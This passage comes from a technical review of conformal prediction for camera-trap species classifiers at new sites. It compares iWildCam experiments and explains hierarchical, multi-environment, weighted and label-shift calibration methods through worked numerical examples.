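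Kasa and colleagues also tried the simple rule of adding labels until their probabilities sum to 90%. These sets covered 76% of the images, with 2.5 labels on average, so the classifier's probabilities overstated coverage by at least 14 percentage points. A conformal threshold, set using labelled images from familiar cameras, came closer but still fell six points short of the target. On ImageNet-V2, however, the simple rule covered 88% of the images, compared with 81% for the conformal threshold, though its sets averaged 11.7 labels compared with 2.5 for the conformal threshold.

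Both experiments provide good evidence of undercoverage on this benchmark, but weaker evidence of how large it would be elsewhere. Assuming the within-camera correlation of 0.1 used earlier, a coverage of 84% on 48 cameras with equal numbers of images has a margin of error of about ±3.3 points, and unequal numbers would widen it. The two papers probably also share test cameras, in which case the second result does not come from an independent sample of locations.

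Neither paper reports coverage for each camera or for animal images alone. If 35% of the images are empty and the prediction sets cover 99% of those, 84% coverage overall would mean only 76% coverage for animal images.

### The two protocols

| | Kasa and colleagues | Correia and Louizos |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | ResNet-50 released with WILDS | ResNet-50 trained for the experiment |
| Starting weights | From ImageNet | None ("from scratch") |
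| Score | LAC | LAC |
| Calibration cameras | The training cameras | Unclear whether new to the network |
| Calibration images | 7,314 or a part of them | 300 |
| Test images | 42,791 | 10,000 |
| Repetitions | None reported | 10 random seeds |
| Uncorrected result | 84%, 3.9 labels | 79.6%, 24.4 labels |
| Threshold from the test distribution | Not reported | 90.0%, 51.6 labels |

Two entries are uncertain because the papers describe their splits in more than one way. Kasa and colleagues first describe all 7,314 validation images from familiar cameras as calibration data, then say they split this set. The difference hardly matters, since even half of the images would be a large calibration set. The appendix of Correia and Louizos describes separate validation cameras, which suggests that the calibration cameras were new to the network, but their main text describes dividing one set of data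 into training and calibration parts, which could put the same cameras in both.

The last row of the table shows results for a reference threshold that Correia and Louizos computed from labelled images of the test distribution and call "optimal". It reached 90% coverage, as expected, but the sets contained 51.6 of the 182 labels on average, so a reviewer would have to consider more than a quarter of the list even with the right threshold.

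### What could make the sets six times larger

Every label in a LAC set has at least the cut-off probability, so a set cannot have more labels than one divided by the cut-off. An average of 24.4 labels means the cut-off was typically no higher than about 0.04. Since the threshold is near the 90th percentile of the calibration scores, the classifier gave the true label a probability of 4% or less for about one calibration image in ten. For the optimal threshold, the same calculation gives a probability of about 2% or less for one test image in ten.

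A weaker classifier is the most likely explanation. The WILDS network learned general visual features from ImageNet first, while the other network was trained only on iWildCam, where many species have few images. But neither paper reports its classifier's accuracy on iWildCam, and neither tests the effect of pretraining by comparing the two starting points. Differences in training settings could also make one network's probabilities flatter, and no experiment separates this from poor ranking. Reporting how often the true label is among the top five or ten would help distinguish the two. If it were among the top ten for 90% of images, returning ten labels every time would reach 90% coverage with far fewer than 51.6 labels.

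The choice of calibration cameras could explain part of the difference in the uncorrected sets. Calibration cameras that the network had never seen would have produced higher scores, and so a lower cut-off and larger sets. Neither paper tested this by changing only the cameras. The choice of cameras cannot explain the 51.6 labels, because the threshold for that result came from the test distribution.

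The number of calibration images is an unlikely cause. The set size of 24.4 labels had a standard deviation of 5.6 over ten seeds, so unlucky draws of 300 images would hardly explain a difference of 20 labels. Correia and Louizos also varied the number of calibration images on iWildCam and measured the gap between intended and actual coverage, averaged over all possible coverage targets. Without correction, the gap was 14.5 points with 300 images and 13.9 with 3,000.

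Results on the corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C also suggest that calibration size makes little difference when the classifier is the same. Both papers used what appears to be the same ready-made ResNet-50, but one used 25,000 calibration images and the other used 300. Their uncorrected coverage agrees to within about one percentage point for the four corruptions that can be compared, at mild, medium and severe levels.

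The choice of test images remains a possible factor. Kasa and colleagues used the full WILDS test set, including its empty images. Correia and Louizos do not say how they selected their 10,000 images or whether they removed any. A larger share of animal images would probably make the sets larger, but a sixfold increase from this alone seems implausible. Testing the released WILDS network under both protocols, on the same images, would settle most of these questions with little effort.

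### Reading coverage and set size together

ImageNet-C shows how misleading the set size can be when coverage is not equal. These are the averages that Correia and Louizos report over 15 kinds of corruption:

| Severity of corruption | Uncorrected coverage | Uncorrected set size | Set size with the optimal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.7% | 2.7 | 10.7 |
| 3 | 58.7% | 3.3 | 80.1 |
| 5 | 29.8% | 3.3 | 338.6 |

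The uncorrected sets hardly grew even as coverage fell sharply. They looked equally useful at medium and severe corruption, but at the severe level they left out the true label for seven in ten images. The last column shows how difficult the images had become for the classifier.

The iWildCam results can be read the same way. A correction that only rescales the scores (explained in a later section) took the classifier of Kasa and colleagues from 84% coverage with 3.9 labels per set to 88% with 5.5. The other classifier reached 90% with 51.6. At similar coverage, the classifiers therefore probably differ by more than the sixfold gap in the uncorrected results.

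Coverage measures how well the threshold fits the site, and set size at equal coverage measures how well the classifier can tell the species apart there. A better classifier may improve both, since its scores may also change less at a new camera, but low coverage and large sets need different fixes. A team with 84% coverage and small reference sets can gain a lot from a better threshold. If the reference sets contain 50 labels, a better threshold would restore the coverage but leave the reviewers with most of their work, so the team needs a better classifier first.

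## Calibrating on many camera locations

Kasa and colleagues set their iWildCam threshold on cameras that had also supplied training images, and the resulting prediction sets included the correct label for only 84% of the images at new cameras. A project with labelled images from many locations can train the classifier on some locations and set the threshold on others. The calibration locations are then new to the classifier, as the next location will be, and the differences among them suggest how much the next one might differ.

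### When one location can stand for another

Split conformal prediction assumes that a new image is drawn from the same population as the calibration images. The methods in this section make this assumption about locations instead, so the images from one location can all show the same fallen log and the same three species, as long as the locations are exchangeable.

A sampling plan can ensure that calibration locations differ from new ones only by chance. Suppose a reserve's staff put cameras at 60 random points and label the images from a random 40, using 20 locations for training and 20 for calibration. Even if the reserve contains swamp, ridges and grassland, the 20 calibration locations and the 20 unlabelled ones are equally likely to include each habitat.

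The assumption is much less plausible if people chose the sites deliberately. For example, the first cameras may be along roads, where they are easy to service, and the new ones in dense forest. Moving to another country is worse, because calibration locations in Idaho provide almost no information about how high the scores will be in Malawi. In principle the project could treat each country as one unit, but a 90% target would then require labelled images from at least nine countries besides those used for training, as the next method shows.

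### Giving every location the same weight

Lee and colleagues call their method hierarchical conformal prediction (HCP). It builds on *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018). HCP targets hierarchical coverage, the probability that the prediction set for a random image from a new location contains the true label.

Let K be the number of calibration locations, and let Fₖ(t) be the share of images at location k whose true label has a score of at most t. The HCP threshold is the smallest t for which

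(F₁(t) + … + F_K(t)) / (K + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

HCP gives each of the K calibration locations a weight of 1/(K+1), split equally among its images. In the earlier example of one camera with 9,000 images and nine with 200 each, an image from a quiet camera therefore counts 45 times as much as one from the busy camera. The K weights add up to K/(K+1), and HCP places the remaining 1/(K+1) at a score of infinity to represent the new location, whose scores are unknown.

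To see why this works, suppose we knew the new location's scores. For any threshold, we could compute the fraction of each location's scores at or below it, then average those fractions over all K + 1 locations. We would choose the lowest threshold at which this average reaches 1 − α. Since the locations are exchangeable, the score of a random image from the new location would be at or below that threshold with probability at least 1 − α. Replacing the unknown scores with infinity can only raise the threshold, so the guarantee still holds.

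Equivalently, HCP raises the threshold until coverage averaged over the calibration locations reaches (1 − α)(K + 1)/K, which is stricter than the 1 − α target. For a 90% target, the required coverage is 90.9% with 100 locations, 94.5% with 20 and 99% with ten. With nine it is 100%, so the threshold is the highest score of any calibration image, and a single mislabelled frame could determine it. With eight or fewer, the threshold is infinite and every set contains every label, however many images each location has.

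Coverage exceeds the target by at most 2/(K+1) if no scores are tied between locations. This bound is about 2 percentage points with 100 locations and 9.5 with 20, so the sets that guarantee coverage may be unnecessarily large when a project has few calibration locations.

Dunn and colleagues had proposed several ways of setting the threshold. One, Pooling CDFs, averages over the K locations without reserving any weight for the new one. Lee and colleagues show that its coverage can fall short of the target by up to (1 − α)/(K + 1), or 8.2 points with ten locations and a 90% target. Another, Subsampling Once, draws one random image from each location and applies ordinary split conformal prediction to them. This is valid but leaves most of the labels unused. Repeating the draw many times and combining the results gives nearly the same threshold as HCP.

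Lee and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data with an 80% target. The task was to predict a number, so the size of a prediction is the width of an interval:

| Method | 10 calibration groups of 2 | 50 calibration groups of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| HCP | 85.5%, width 5.4 | 81.3%, width 3.8 |
| Pooling CDFs | 76.6%, width 4.4 | 79.5%, width 3.7 |
| Subsampling Once | 81.8%, width 4.8 | 80.5%, width 3.9 |

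With 50 groups, the three methods had nearly the same average coverage. But the coverage of Subsampling Once had a standard deviation of about 5.6 points between repetitions, compared with 3.1 for HCP, because its threshold depended on only 50 observations. With ten groups, coverage was above the target for HCP and below it for Pooling CDFs.

### Reaching the target at most new locations

HCP controls only an average over locations. The multi-environment split method in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* instead provides (α, δ)-coverage, which limits the risk of missing the target at a new location to δ. The method uses two quantiles, one within locations and one across them:

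1. Divide the labelled locations at random into training and calibration locations, and train the classifier on the first group.
2. At each calibration location, sort the scores of the true labels and take the one at position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where n is the number of images there. This is the location's quantile, the threshold that the location would have needed on its own.
3. Sort the K location quantiles and take the one at position ⌈(K+1)(1−δ)⌉. This is the threshold for every image at a new location.

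Suppose a project has nine calibration locations and α = 0.1, and the location quantiles are 0.62, 0.70, 0.74, 0.80, 0.83, 0.88, 0.91, 0.95 and 0.99. For δ = 0.2, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is 0.95. Other choices of δ give:

| δ | Position | Threshold | Lowest probability a label needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.83 | 17% |
| 0.2 | 8 | 0.95 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.99 | 1% |
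| 0.05 | 10 | infinite | none, so every species enters |

The new location also has a quantile, which the project can't compute without labels. Under exchangeability, it is equally likely to have any rank among the ten, so there is at least an 80% probability that it is no higher than the eighth-lowest of the nine known quantiles. In that case, 0.95 covers at least 90% of the images there. This is the same rank argument as in split conformal prediction, with locations in place of images.

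For δ = 0.05 the method needs the tenth smallest of nine numbers. To get a finite threshold, the position must not exceed K, so (K + 1)(1 − δ) ≤ K, which gives

K ≥ 1/δ − 1.

The minimum is four calibration locations for δ = 0.2, nine for δ = 0.1, 19 for δ = 0.05 and 99 for δ = 0.01. With exactly the minimum number, the hardest location determines the threshold. The 32 new validation cameras in the WILDS version of iWildCam are enough for δ = 0.05, but the threshold would still be the highest of the 32 quantiles.

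K is the number of calibration locations only. The printed algorithm mistakenly uses the symbol for all labelled locations at this step, although the proof uses the correct number. With 25 training locations, 25 calibration locations and δ = 0.2, a programmer who followed the printed algorithm would need to find the 41st smallest of 25 numbers, which is impossible. The paper's restatement of HCP has a similar error, using the number of training locations instead of the number of calibration locations.

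Each location also needs at least nine images for its quantile to be finite at α = 0.1. A camera with five images has an infinite quantile and counts as the hardest possible location. If two of the nine locations in the example had so few images, the threshold for δ = 0.2 would be infinite. Leaving such cameras out avoids this, but the guarantee then applies only to new locations with at least nine images.

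The 80% in the example is an average over possible draws of the calibration locations. With only nine locations, the share of new locations at which the threshold is high enough varies widely between draws, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points by the Beta formula from the section on margins of error. In about one draw in 14, the threshold is high enough at fewer than 60% of new locations. With 99 calibration locations, the standard deviation would be 4 points.

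Even with a lucky draw, the same threshold applies to easy and hard locations. The location with a quantile of 0.62 reaches 90% coverage if its sets include only labels with a probability of at least 38%. At the shared threshold of 0.95, its sets include every label with a probability of at least 5%, so reviewers there have to read many unnecessary labels.

### Using every location for training and calibration

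Splitting the labelled locations between training and calibration leaves fewer for training. The jackknife-minmax method, from the same paper, avoids the split by training one network per labelled location on all the other locations. It computes each location's quantile with the network trained without that location, and uses the ⌈(m+1)(1−δ)⌉th smallest quantile as the threshold, where m is the number of labelled locations. The prediction set for a new image contains every label whose score from at least one of the m networks is at or below the threshold.

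The method provides the same (α, δ)-coverage, and all m locations count towards the minimum. However, it requires more computation and is conservative. With 50 locations, the project has to train 50 networks and run all of them on every new image, and one network's mistake is enough to add a label to the prediction set. A less conservative version, which takes a quantile over the networks instead of accepting a label from any of them, did not reach the required coverage in the paper's test.

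Which method gives smaller sets depends on the number of locations. One experiment predicted dopamine concentrations from the currents in five electrodes, treating each electrode as a location. The jackknife gave shorter intervals than the split method, which had only two or three electrodes left for calibration. Some comparisons used δ = 0.33 because at smaller values the split method returned the whole range from 0 to 2,000 nanomolar. With 50 camera locations, the split method gave smaller sets than the jackknife.

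### Adjusting the threshold with a few labels

A few labelled images from the new site can show whether it is easy or hard. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* uses them to rescale the threshold, which it calls resizing:

1. Label a small random sample of images from the new site, for example 20.
2. Draw a random sample of the same size from each calibration location. In every sample, including the one from the new site, take a high quantile of the true labels' scores as the location's resizing factor.
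3. At each calibration location, divide the scores of the remaining images by the factor and compute the location quantile from these ratios.
4. Take the 1 − δ quantile across locations as before, then multiply it by the new site's factor.

Rescaling suits a score with no upper limit, such as the negative logarithm of a label's probability. Without rescaling, this score would give the same sets as one minus the probability, because both rank all labels in the same order. Suppose the quantile across locations is 0.8. An easy site with a factor of 1.5 has a threshold of 1.2, so its sets include labels with a probability of at least 30%. A hard site with a factor of 4 has a threshold of 3.2, which lowers the minimum probability to 4%.

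The guarantee still holds for the unlabelled images at the new site, because every location goes through the same procedure. The sample must be random, because the first 20 images after installation may come from two or three bursts and show only one species. The experiments used the 95% quantile for the factor. With 20 images, this is the highest score, so one blurred animal can double the threshold. Full recalibration at the new site would need no data from other locations, but it usually requires more labels.

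*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* extends HCP to the same situation. It uses half of the early observations from the new group to adjust the predictions to that group and adds the other half to the calibration data. The calculation needs a total size for the new group, so the method uses the size of a randomly chosen calibration group and then removes that calibration group.

For camera traps, adding the labelled images to the calibration data would help very little. With 21 calibration locations of 194 images each (the iWildCam median) and 20 labelled images from the new site, HCP places 1/22, or 4.5%, of the weight at infinity, and the extended method places (194 − 20)/(21 × 184), also 4.5%. Any gain would have to come from using the other ten images to adjust the classifier's scores to the site.

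The extended method also assumes that the number of observations in a group carries no information about the group. That is doubtful for camera traps, where windblown grass produces many images and an unusually high share of empty ones. The original HCP allows the number of images to depend on the kind of location. So far, the evidence for the extension comes from simulations and US census income data, not from images.

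### The species experiment

In the multi-environment paper's iWildCam experiment, each of the 20 repetitions drew 50 of the 219 filtered locations for training and calibration and used the other 169 for testing. The data had 57 labels, with an average of 874 images per location. The classifier was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

With δ = 0.33, the methods should reach their coverage target at 67% or more of the test locations. In the plots, the actual share ranged from roughly 65% to 95%, depending on the target and the method. But the sets were large, averaging about 25 to 55 of the 57 labels with a 95% coverage target within each location, and they grew as the required share of locations rose.

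The locations that met the 95% target had an average coverage of about 99% or more. This excess coverage is the drawback of choosing a threshold for hard locations. If half of the 50 locations were used for calibration, as in the dopamine experiment, then with δ = 0.05 the hardest of those 25 locations set the threshold for all the others.

Resizing with 20 labelled images per location reduced the average set size at δ = 0.05, and the paper reports that coverage remained valid. Resizing also made HCP sets smaller, but in that test the resizing factor came from all the labels at the test location, so the gain should be smaller in a real project. HCP's average set sizes ranged from about 10 to 50 labels for coverage targets between 80% and 97.5%.

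In the paper, HCP and the split method produced sets of similar size when they covered the same share of test images. A project can therefore choose between them based on whether it needs good average coverage or good coverage at most of its sites.

The set sizes probably overstate what a well-trained classifier would need. The classifier was trained on half of 50 locations, or about 22,000 images at 874 per location, compared with 129,809 training images in WILDS. Kasa and colleagues' sets, from the WILDS network, averaged only 3.9 labels, although they also fell short of their target. A survey team would most want to see results from a classifier trained on hundreds of cameras and combined with one of these location-based thresholds, but no published experiment seems to have tried this with either threshold.

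The filtering makes the experiment easier in other ways. If the experiment started from the 323 cameras in WILDS, the filtering removed about a third of them for having too few images, and those cameras would have had the least certain quantiles.

The filter also removed labels found at fewer than 5% of the remaining locations (fewer than 11 locations). Species with a small range are therefore missing from both the training data and the test. A real project can't remove images of these species in advance, because it doesn't know which images they are. The guarantee would also apply to these images if the calibration data included images of such species, but the prediction sets would then have to be even larger.

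Finally, the test locations were drawn at random from the same 219 locations as the calibration locations, so the two groups are exchangeable. The experiment therefore checks the method when its assumption holds and shows what must be given up for the guarantee, but it does not test how the method performs when a survey moves to a new region.

### Thresholds for groups known in advance

Some differences between images are visible before anyone labels them. A project can sort its calibration images into groups, such as day and night, compute a separate threshold for each group, and apply to each new image the threshold of its group. If the new images in each group are exchangeable with that group's calibration images, coverage reaches the target in every group.

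Melki, Bombrun and colleagues (2023), in *Group-Conditional Conformal Prediction via Quantile Regression Calibration for Crop and Weed Classification*, show why this can be worth doing. They grouped 218,000 field images, with six labels, from eight places in Europe by place and by whether the sky was sunny or overcast. With one shared APS threshold and a 90% target, the prediction sets covered 89.6% of the images overall, but coverage ranged from 87.2% to 99.0% across the 15 groups. In six of the seven places with both kinds of sky, coverage was lower in sunny conditions.

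Group thresholds can even out such differences because the images to be classified come from places that already have calibration images. An unseen camera has no calibration images, so it can't have its own threshold. Using the threshold of the most similar known camera may work well, but it comes with no guarantee.

*Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) covers an intermediate case, in which a new observation comes from one of several known sources, such as hospitals, and the sets must reach the target for each source. With a single score, the simplest method is to use the highest of the sources' thresholds. In the example with nine locations, this is 0.99, the same as the multi-environment threshold for δ = 0.1. It is certain to be high enough for the nine known locations and has a 90% probability of being high enough for a tenth.

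A project can still set separate day and night thresholds for a new camera, because its images also have a time stamp. But splitting images by time of day doesn't make those from a new camera exchangeable with those from old ones. The project should therefore apply HCP or the multi-environment method separately to the day and night images. Each calculation needs the minimum number of calibration locations, and a camera that recorded only by day doesn't count towards the minimum for night.

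A reserve manager might want a guarantee for one particular unseen site, rather than for most sites of its kind. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* proves that this is essentially impossible without further assumptions. The site may be so rare in type that no calibration location resembles it, and its labels could then follow any pattern without affecting the calibration data. The proof covers numerical predictions, where a method with such a guarantee would have to return infinitely long intervals most of the time. For species recognition, the counterpart would be a set containing nearly every candidate species.

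Guarantees for broad types of site are feasible. In a reserve with both forest and grassland, researchers could calibrate prediction sets separately for each habitat. They would need at least nine calibration locations per habitat for δ = 0.1.

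## Reweighting calibration images to match a new site

Separate thresholds for forest and grassland only work if someone has first sorted the sites into types. A month of unlabelled images from a camera gives more detail than a site type, including how often the camera records at night, how far away the animals usually stand and how much vegetation is in the frame. Weighted conformal prediction uses such images to weight each calibration image so that the calibration set as a whole resembles the new site.

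### From equal chances to weights

In the earlier day-and-night example, 80% of the calibration images were day images, and the threshold covered 96% of day images and 66% of night images. At a new site with equal numbers of each, the same threshold would cover only 81% of images. Reweighting corrects this by giving each calibration image a weight equal to the share of its kind at the new site divided by the share of its kind in the calibration set. Day images get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and night images get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The threshold then rises until the calibration images with scores at or below it make up 90% of the total weight.

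For images in general, the weight is the density ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x), where p(x) and q(x) are the probability densities of image x among old and new images. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, derived the exact threshold from these weights. Imagine that someone shuffles the n calibration images together with the new one and doesn't say which is which. Under exchangeability, each of the n + 1 images is the new one with probability 1/(n+1). Under covariate shift, image i is the new one with probability

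w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(xₙ₊₁)).

The density of any arrangement is the product of p over all the images, times w for the image in the new position. The product is the same for every arrangement, so it cancels, and the relative probability of each arrangement depends only on the weight. The probability of each label given its image also cancels, because covariate shift assumes it is the same at both sites.

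The threshold is the lowest score at which the sum of these probabilities, added in order of increasing score, reaches 1 − α. The new image's probability is assigned to a score of infinity because its actual score is unknown. If all weights are equal, this is split conformal prediction. With the true weights, the sets cover at least 1 − α of the new images on average. Multiplying all the weights by a constant does not change the sets.

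With a 90% target, the threshold is finite only if the calibration weights add up to at least nine times the new image's weight. Otherwise, the prediction set includes every species. This can happen for a kind of image that is common at the new site but very rare in the calibration set.

### Learning the weights without labels

Nobody knows p and q for photographs, but a classifier can estimate their ratio. Mix old and new images, train the classifier to tell the two groups apart, and let p̂(x) be its probability that image x is new. The estimated weight is

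ŵ(x) = p̂(x) / (1 − p̂(x)).

An image with p̂ = 0.8 gets a weight of 4. If there are more old images than new ones, all weights shrink by the same factor, which is harmless. Computing the weights doesn't require species labels.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the idea on 1,503 noise measurements from aircraft wing sections, with five features per measurement and an artificial shift. With a 90% target, coverage averaged 82.2% without weights, 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. Malz, Ashton and Colombo (2026), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Gravitational Wave Detection with Weighted Conformal Prediction*, also used few features. They combined the outputs of four search programs, a total of eight numbers per candidate signal. On simulated data, weights from a simple random forest restored the coverage.

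Photographs are much harder to reweight because the background reveals which camera took them. If every new image contains the same fallen log, a good classifier will separate old images from new ones almost perfectly, and its probabilities will all lie near 0 or 1. Small errors near 1 change the weight greatly, since p̂ = 0.98 gives a weight of 49, 0.99 gives 99 and 0.999 gives 999. In the wing-section test, the random forest sometimes returned a probability of exactly 1, which gives an infinite weight, so Tibshirani and colleagues limited the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

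They also suggest avoiding the high-dimensional problem by computing the weights from a single simple variable when the shift comes entirely from that variable. For a camera with a new recording schedule, this could be the hour of the day. The method assumes that the mix of images taken at any given hour is the same before and after the change, which is plausible for a camera that stays in place but not for one at a new site.

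### When one image outweighs the rest

Suppose 99 calibration images have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 50. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

(Σw)² / Σw² = 149² / (99 + 2,500) ≈ 8.5,

so the 100 images are worth about as much as eight or nine equally weighted ones. The threshold now depends mostly on a single photograph. For a new image with a weight of 1 and a 90% target, the scores at or below the threshold must hold 135 of the 150 units of weight. If the heavy image is easy, it supplies 50 of them, and the threshold is only the 85th smallest of the other 99 scores. If it is harder than at least 85 of the others, its own score is the threshold. For a new image that also has a weight of 50, the threshold is infinite.

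The rule of thumb worked well in the wing-section test. Coverage varied more between trials for weighted conformal prediction than for ordinary conformal prediction without a shift. When Tibshirani and colleagues reduced the ordinary method's calibration set to the effective sample size, the two methods' coverage varied by nearly the same amount.

Coverage can fall far below the target even when the weights are known exactly. Wang and Goel constructed a case in which about a tenth of the new data comes from a region that hardly ever occurs in the old data. With a 90% target, there is roughly a 1% chance that one calibration point from this region, with a low score and an enormous weight, pulls coverage down to about 10%. The guarantee still holds on average over calibration sets, but it doesn't protect a project whose own calibration set contains such a point.

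A large weight isn't always a problem, though. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), the weight is about 21 in a small region and 0.99 everywhere else. Since weights average 1 over the old data, the region can hold only about 0.05% of that data. The effective sample size is still about 83% of the calibration set's actual size, but the set counts as 21 times smaller under a guarantee that depends only on the largest weight. The effective sample size is therefore better to report than the maximum weight.

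### Capping the weights

Wang and Goel's remedy is to cap the weights at a number B while estimating them, then raise the target to make up for what the cap removes:

1. Choose B.
2. Among weight functions that never exceed B, find the one that minimises the average of w²/2 over old images minus the average of w over new images.
3. Average the fitted weights over further old images. True weights average 1, so the shortfall estimates the lost mass, the share of the new distribution that the capped weights leave out.
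4. Add the lost mass to the target, plus a small allowance for estimation error, and take the weighted quantile.

Step 2 works because averaging w over new images equals averaging w times the true weight over old ones, so the expression is half the mean squared error of the weights, up to a constant. Setting the cap before the fit also keeps a few extreme images from dominating the fit, which trimming the weights afterwards would not do.

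Their example has a single feature x, spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the old data, with true weights w(x) = 1/(2√x). These average 1, but they grow without limit near zero and their squares have an infinite average. The cap applies where x < 1/(4B²), and the lost mass is

∫ (1/(2√x) − B) dx from 0 to 1/(4B²) = 1/(2B) − 1/(4B) = 1/(4B).

Applying the effective-sample formula to the same example shows the trade-off:

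| Cap B | Lost mass | Effective share of calibration images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 94% |
| 5 | 5% | 64% |
| 10 | 2.5% | 54% |
| 40 | 0.6% | 40% |
| none | 0% | tends to 0 as the set grows |

With B = 10, a project that wants 90% coverage would aim for 92.5%. With B = 2, the lost mass is 12.5%, so the raised target exceeds 100% and every set contains every label.

Wang and Goel prove that, with enough data, coverage falls between the original target and the target plus twice the lost mass, apart from small error terms. With B = 10, this puts coverage between 90% and 95%. The guarantee holds for nearly every calibration set, unlike the basic one for weighted conformal prediction. But it assumes the family of weight functions can describe the shift. If it can't, the sets may cover too few images, and the size of this error can't be estimated from the data.

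### Two tests on iWildCam

Wang and Goel ran 30 trials on iWildCam, each with 20 old and 20 new locations, and set a coverage target of 80%. In each trial, they used half of the images from the new locations, without labels, to learn the weights and the other half to measure coverage. The score was one minus the probability from a linear layer on top of a pretrained network, and the weight functions had a similar form.

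They compared capped weights with split conformal prediction, uncapped weights and LR-QR. Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression*, designed LR-QR to avoid estimating the density ratio. It learns a threshold that can vary from image to image, by minimising a loss that penalises scores above the threshold more heavily than scores below it. For an 80% target, the penalty is four times as heavy, and on its own this would place the threshold at the 80% quantile. An additional term in the loss uses unlabelled data to adapt the threshold to the new distribution.

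Average coverage fell clearly short of 80% with split conformal prediction but came close with the other three methods, and it varied least from trial to trial when weights were capped. In a separate comparison of values for the cap B, average coverage stayed near 80% for small B but fell well below it for B = 40 and B = 80. This fits the argument that large weights are hard to learn, but oddly, uncapped weights did better on average than weights capped at 80. One possible reason is that fitting capped weights is a harder optimisation problem, in which the search can stop at a poor solution.

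A weakness of this experiment is that the scoring model may have been trained on the calibration images. Wang and Goel trained the model on the training part of the dataset and drew the 20 old locations from that same part. Neither the main text nor the appendix mentions held-out calibration images. If the model had learned from the calibration images, the threshold would be too low even for familiar cameras, so the shortfall of split conformal prediction may not all be due to the new locations. The effect may be small, since training changed only a linear layer and the weighted methods reached about 80% with the same kind of calibration images. Repeating the test with the 7,314 validation images from familiar cameras would show whether the choice of calibration images contributed to the shortfall.

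The experiment also leaves open how much larger the prediction sets had to be to get the extra coverage, because Wang and Goel report no set sizes for iWildCam. It doesn't show that a small cap is always safe, either. In one of the four shifts they tested on data about crime in US communities, LR-QR and weights with a low cap covered far too few cases, while uncapped weights and high caps did much better.

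Correia and Louizos got a much less encouraging result from learned weights on iWildCam, in the experiment with 300 calibration images described earlier. With a 90% target, weights from an old-versus-new classifier raised coverage only from 79.6% to 80.3%, and the average set size from 24.4 to 25.8 labels. The standard deviation over ten repetitions was more than 3 points, so the gain in coverage could easily be chance. When they also changed the label frequencies, the weights lowered coverage from 82.5% to 80.1%. On the corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C, the weights helped more, but coverage stayed below the target. It rose from 78.7% to 84.0% at the mildest level of corruption and from 29.8% to 48.2% at the most severe.

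Correia and Louizos blame the difficulty of learning density ratios when the two distributions are far apart. The mechanism may be simple. Both iWildCam experiments appear to compute the weighted quantile from the calibration images alone, leaving out the new image's weight. If the backgrounds identify every calibration image as coming from an old site, all of these images get about the same tiny weight, and the threshold stays about where it was without weights. Including the new image's weight would instead make the threshold infinite, which wouldn't help a reviewer either.

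The two experiments differ in too many ways to say why one succeeded. Wang and Goel used pretrained features, whole locations and a lower coverage target, while Correia and Louizos trained their classifier from scratch and learned the weights from 300 unlabelled images. This evidence doesn't justify relying on learned weights to restore coverage at a new camera, although capping the weights and using pretrained features seems more likely to work.

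### Weights for changed species frequencies

Under label shift, the weights depend only on the species, so there is one number per species to estimate instead of a function of the whole image. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) adapted weighted conformal prediction to this case in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*. Suppose deer make up 80% of the calibration images and 40% of the new site's images, while foxes go from 20% to 60%. Each deer image then has a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and each fox image has a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3.

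If the old threshold covers 95% of deer and 70% of foxes, overall coverage falls from 90% to 80% at the new site. Reweighting raises the threshold until overall coverage is back to 90% for the new mix, for example with 96% of deer and 86% of foxes covered. The loss of precision is moderate in this case, with 100 calibration images having an effective sample size of 50.

The new image's own weight depends on its species, which is unknown, so Podkopaev and Ramdas test each candidate label using that label's weight. If the calibration set has 80 deer with weight 0.5 and 20 foxes with weight 3, the share of the total weight placed at infinity is 0.5/100.5, or 0.5%, when testing "deer" and 3/103, or 2.9%, when testing "fox". The threshold for foxes is therefore the same as for deer or slightly higher.

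The new frequencies can come from the classifier's own predictions, corrected for its known errors. Suppose that on labelled old images it calls 90% of deer "deer" and 20% of foxes "deer". At the new site it calls 48% of the images "deer". If d is the true share of deer there, then

0.9d + 0.2(1 − d) = 0.48,

which gives d = 0.4. With more species, this becomes a system of equations whose coefficients form the confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier predicts each label for each true label. Podkopaev and Ramdas use a version that works with the predicted probabilities. They tested it on wine-quality data with three classes and altered class frequencies, where coverage was slightly worse with estimated weights than with the true ones but better than without weights.

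The equations have a unique solution only if the classifier's outputs differ enough between species. Every species at the new site must also occur among the labelled old images. With iWildCam's 182 labels, the matrix has 33,124 entries, and those for rare species would be very noisy.

A more serious assumption is that the classifier's error rates are the same at the new site. Suppose the new background makes foxes harder to recognise, and the classifier calls 40% of them "deer" instead of 20%. It now labels 60% of the images "deer", and the equation gives d = 0.57 instead of 0.4. The weight for foxes falls from 3 to about 2.1, even though foxes now need a higher threshold.

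Setting a separate threshold for each species avoids estimating species frequencies. Under label shift, if coverage is at least 90% for every species, it is at least 90% for any mix of them. But the method requires enough calibration images of every species. Podkopaev and Ramdas also expect it to give larger prediction sets when the species are hard to tell apart.

### New sites as mixtures of known groups

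A middle course between one weight per species and one per image is to weight groups of calibration images. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, assume that the new data is an unknown mixture of known groups. For camera traps, these could be habitats. A second classifier estimates the probability λₖ that a new image belongs to group k, and the threshold is the smallest t for which

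Σₖ λₖ · mₖ(t) / (nₖ + 1) ≥ 1 − α,

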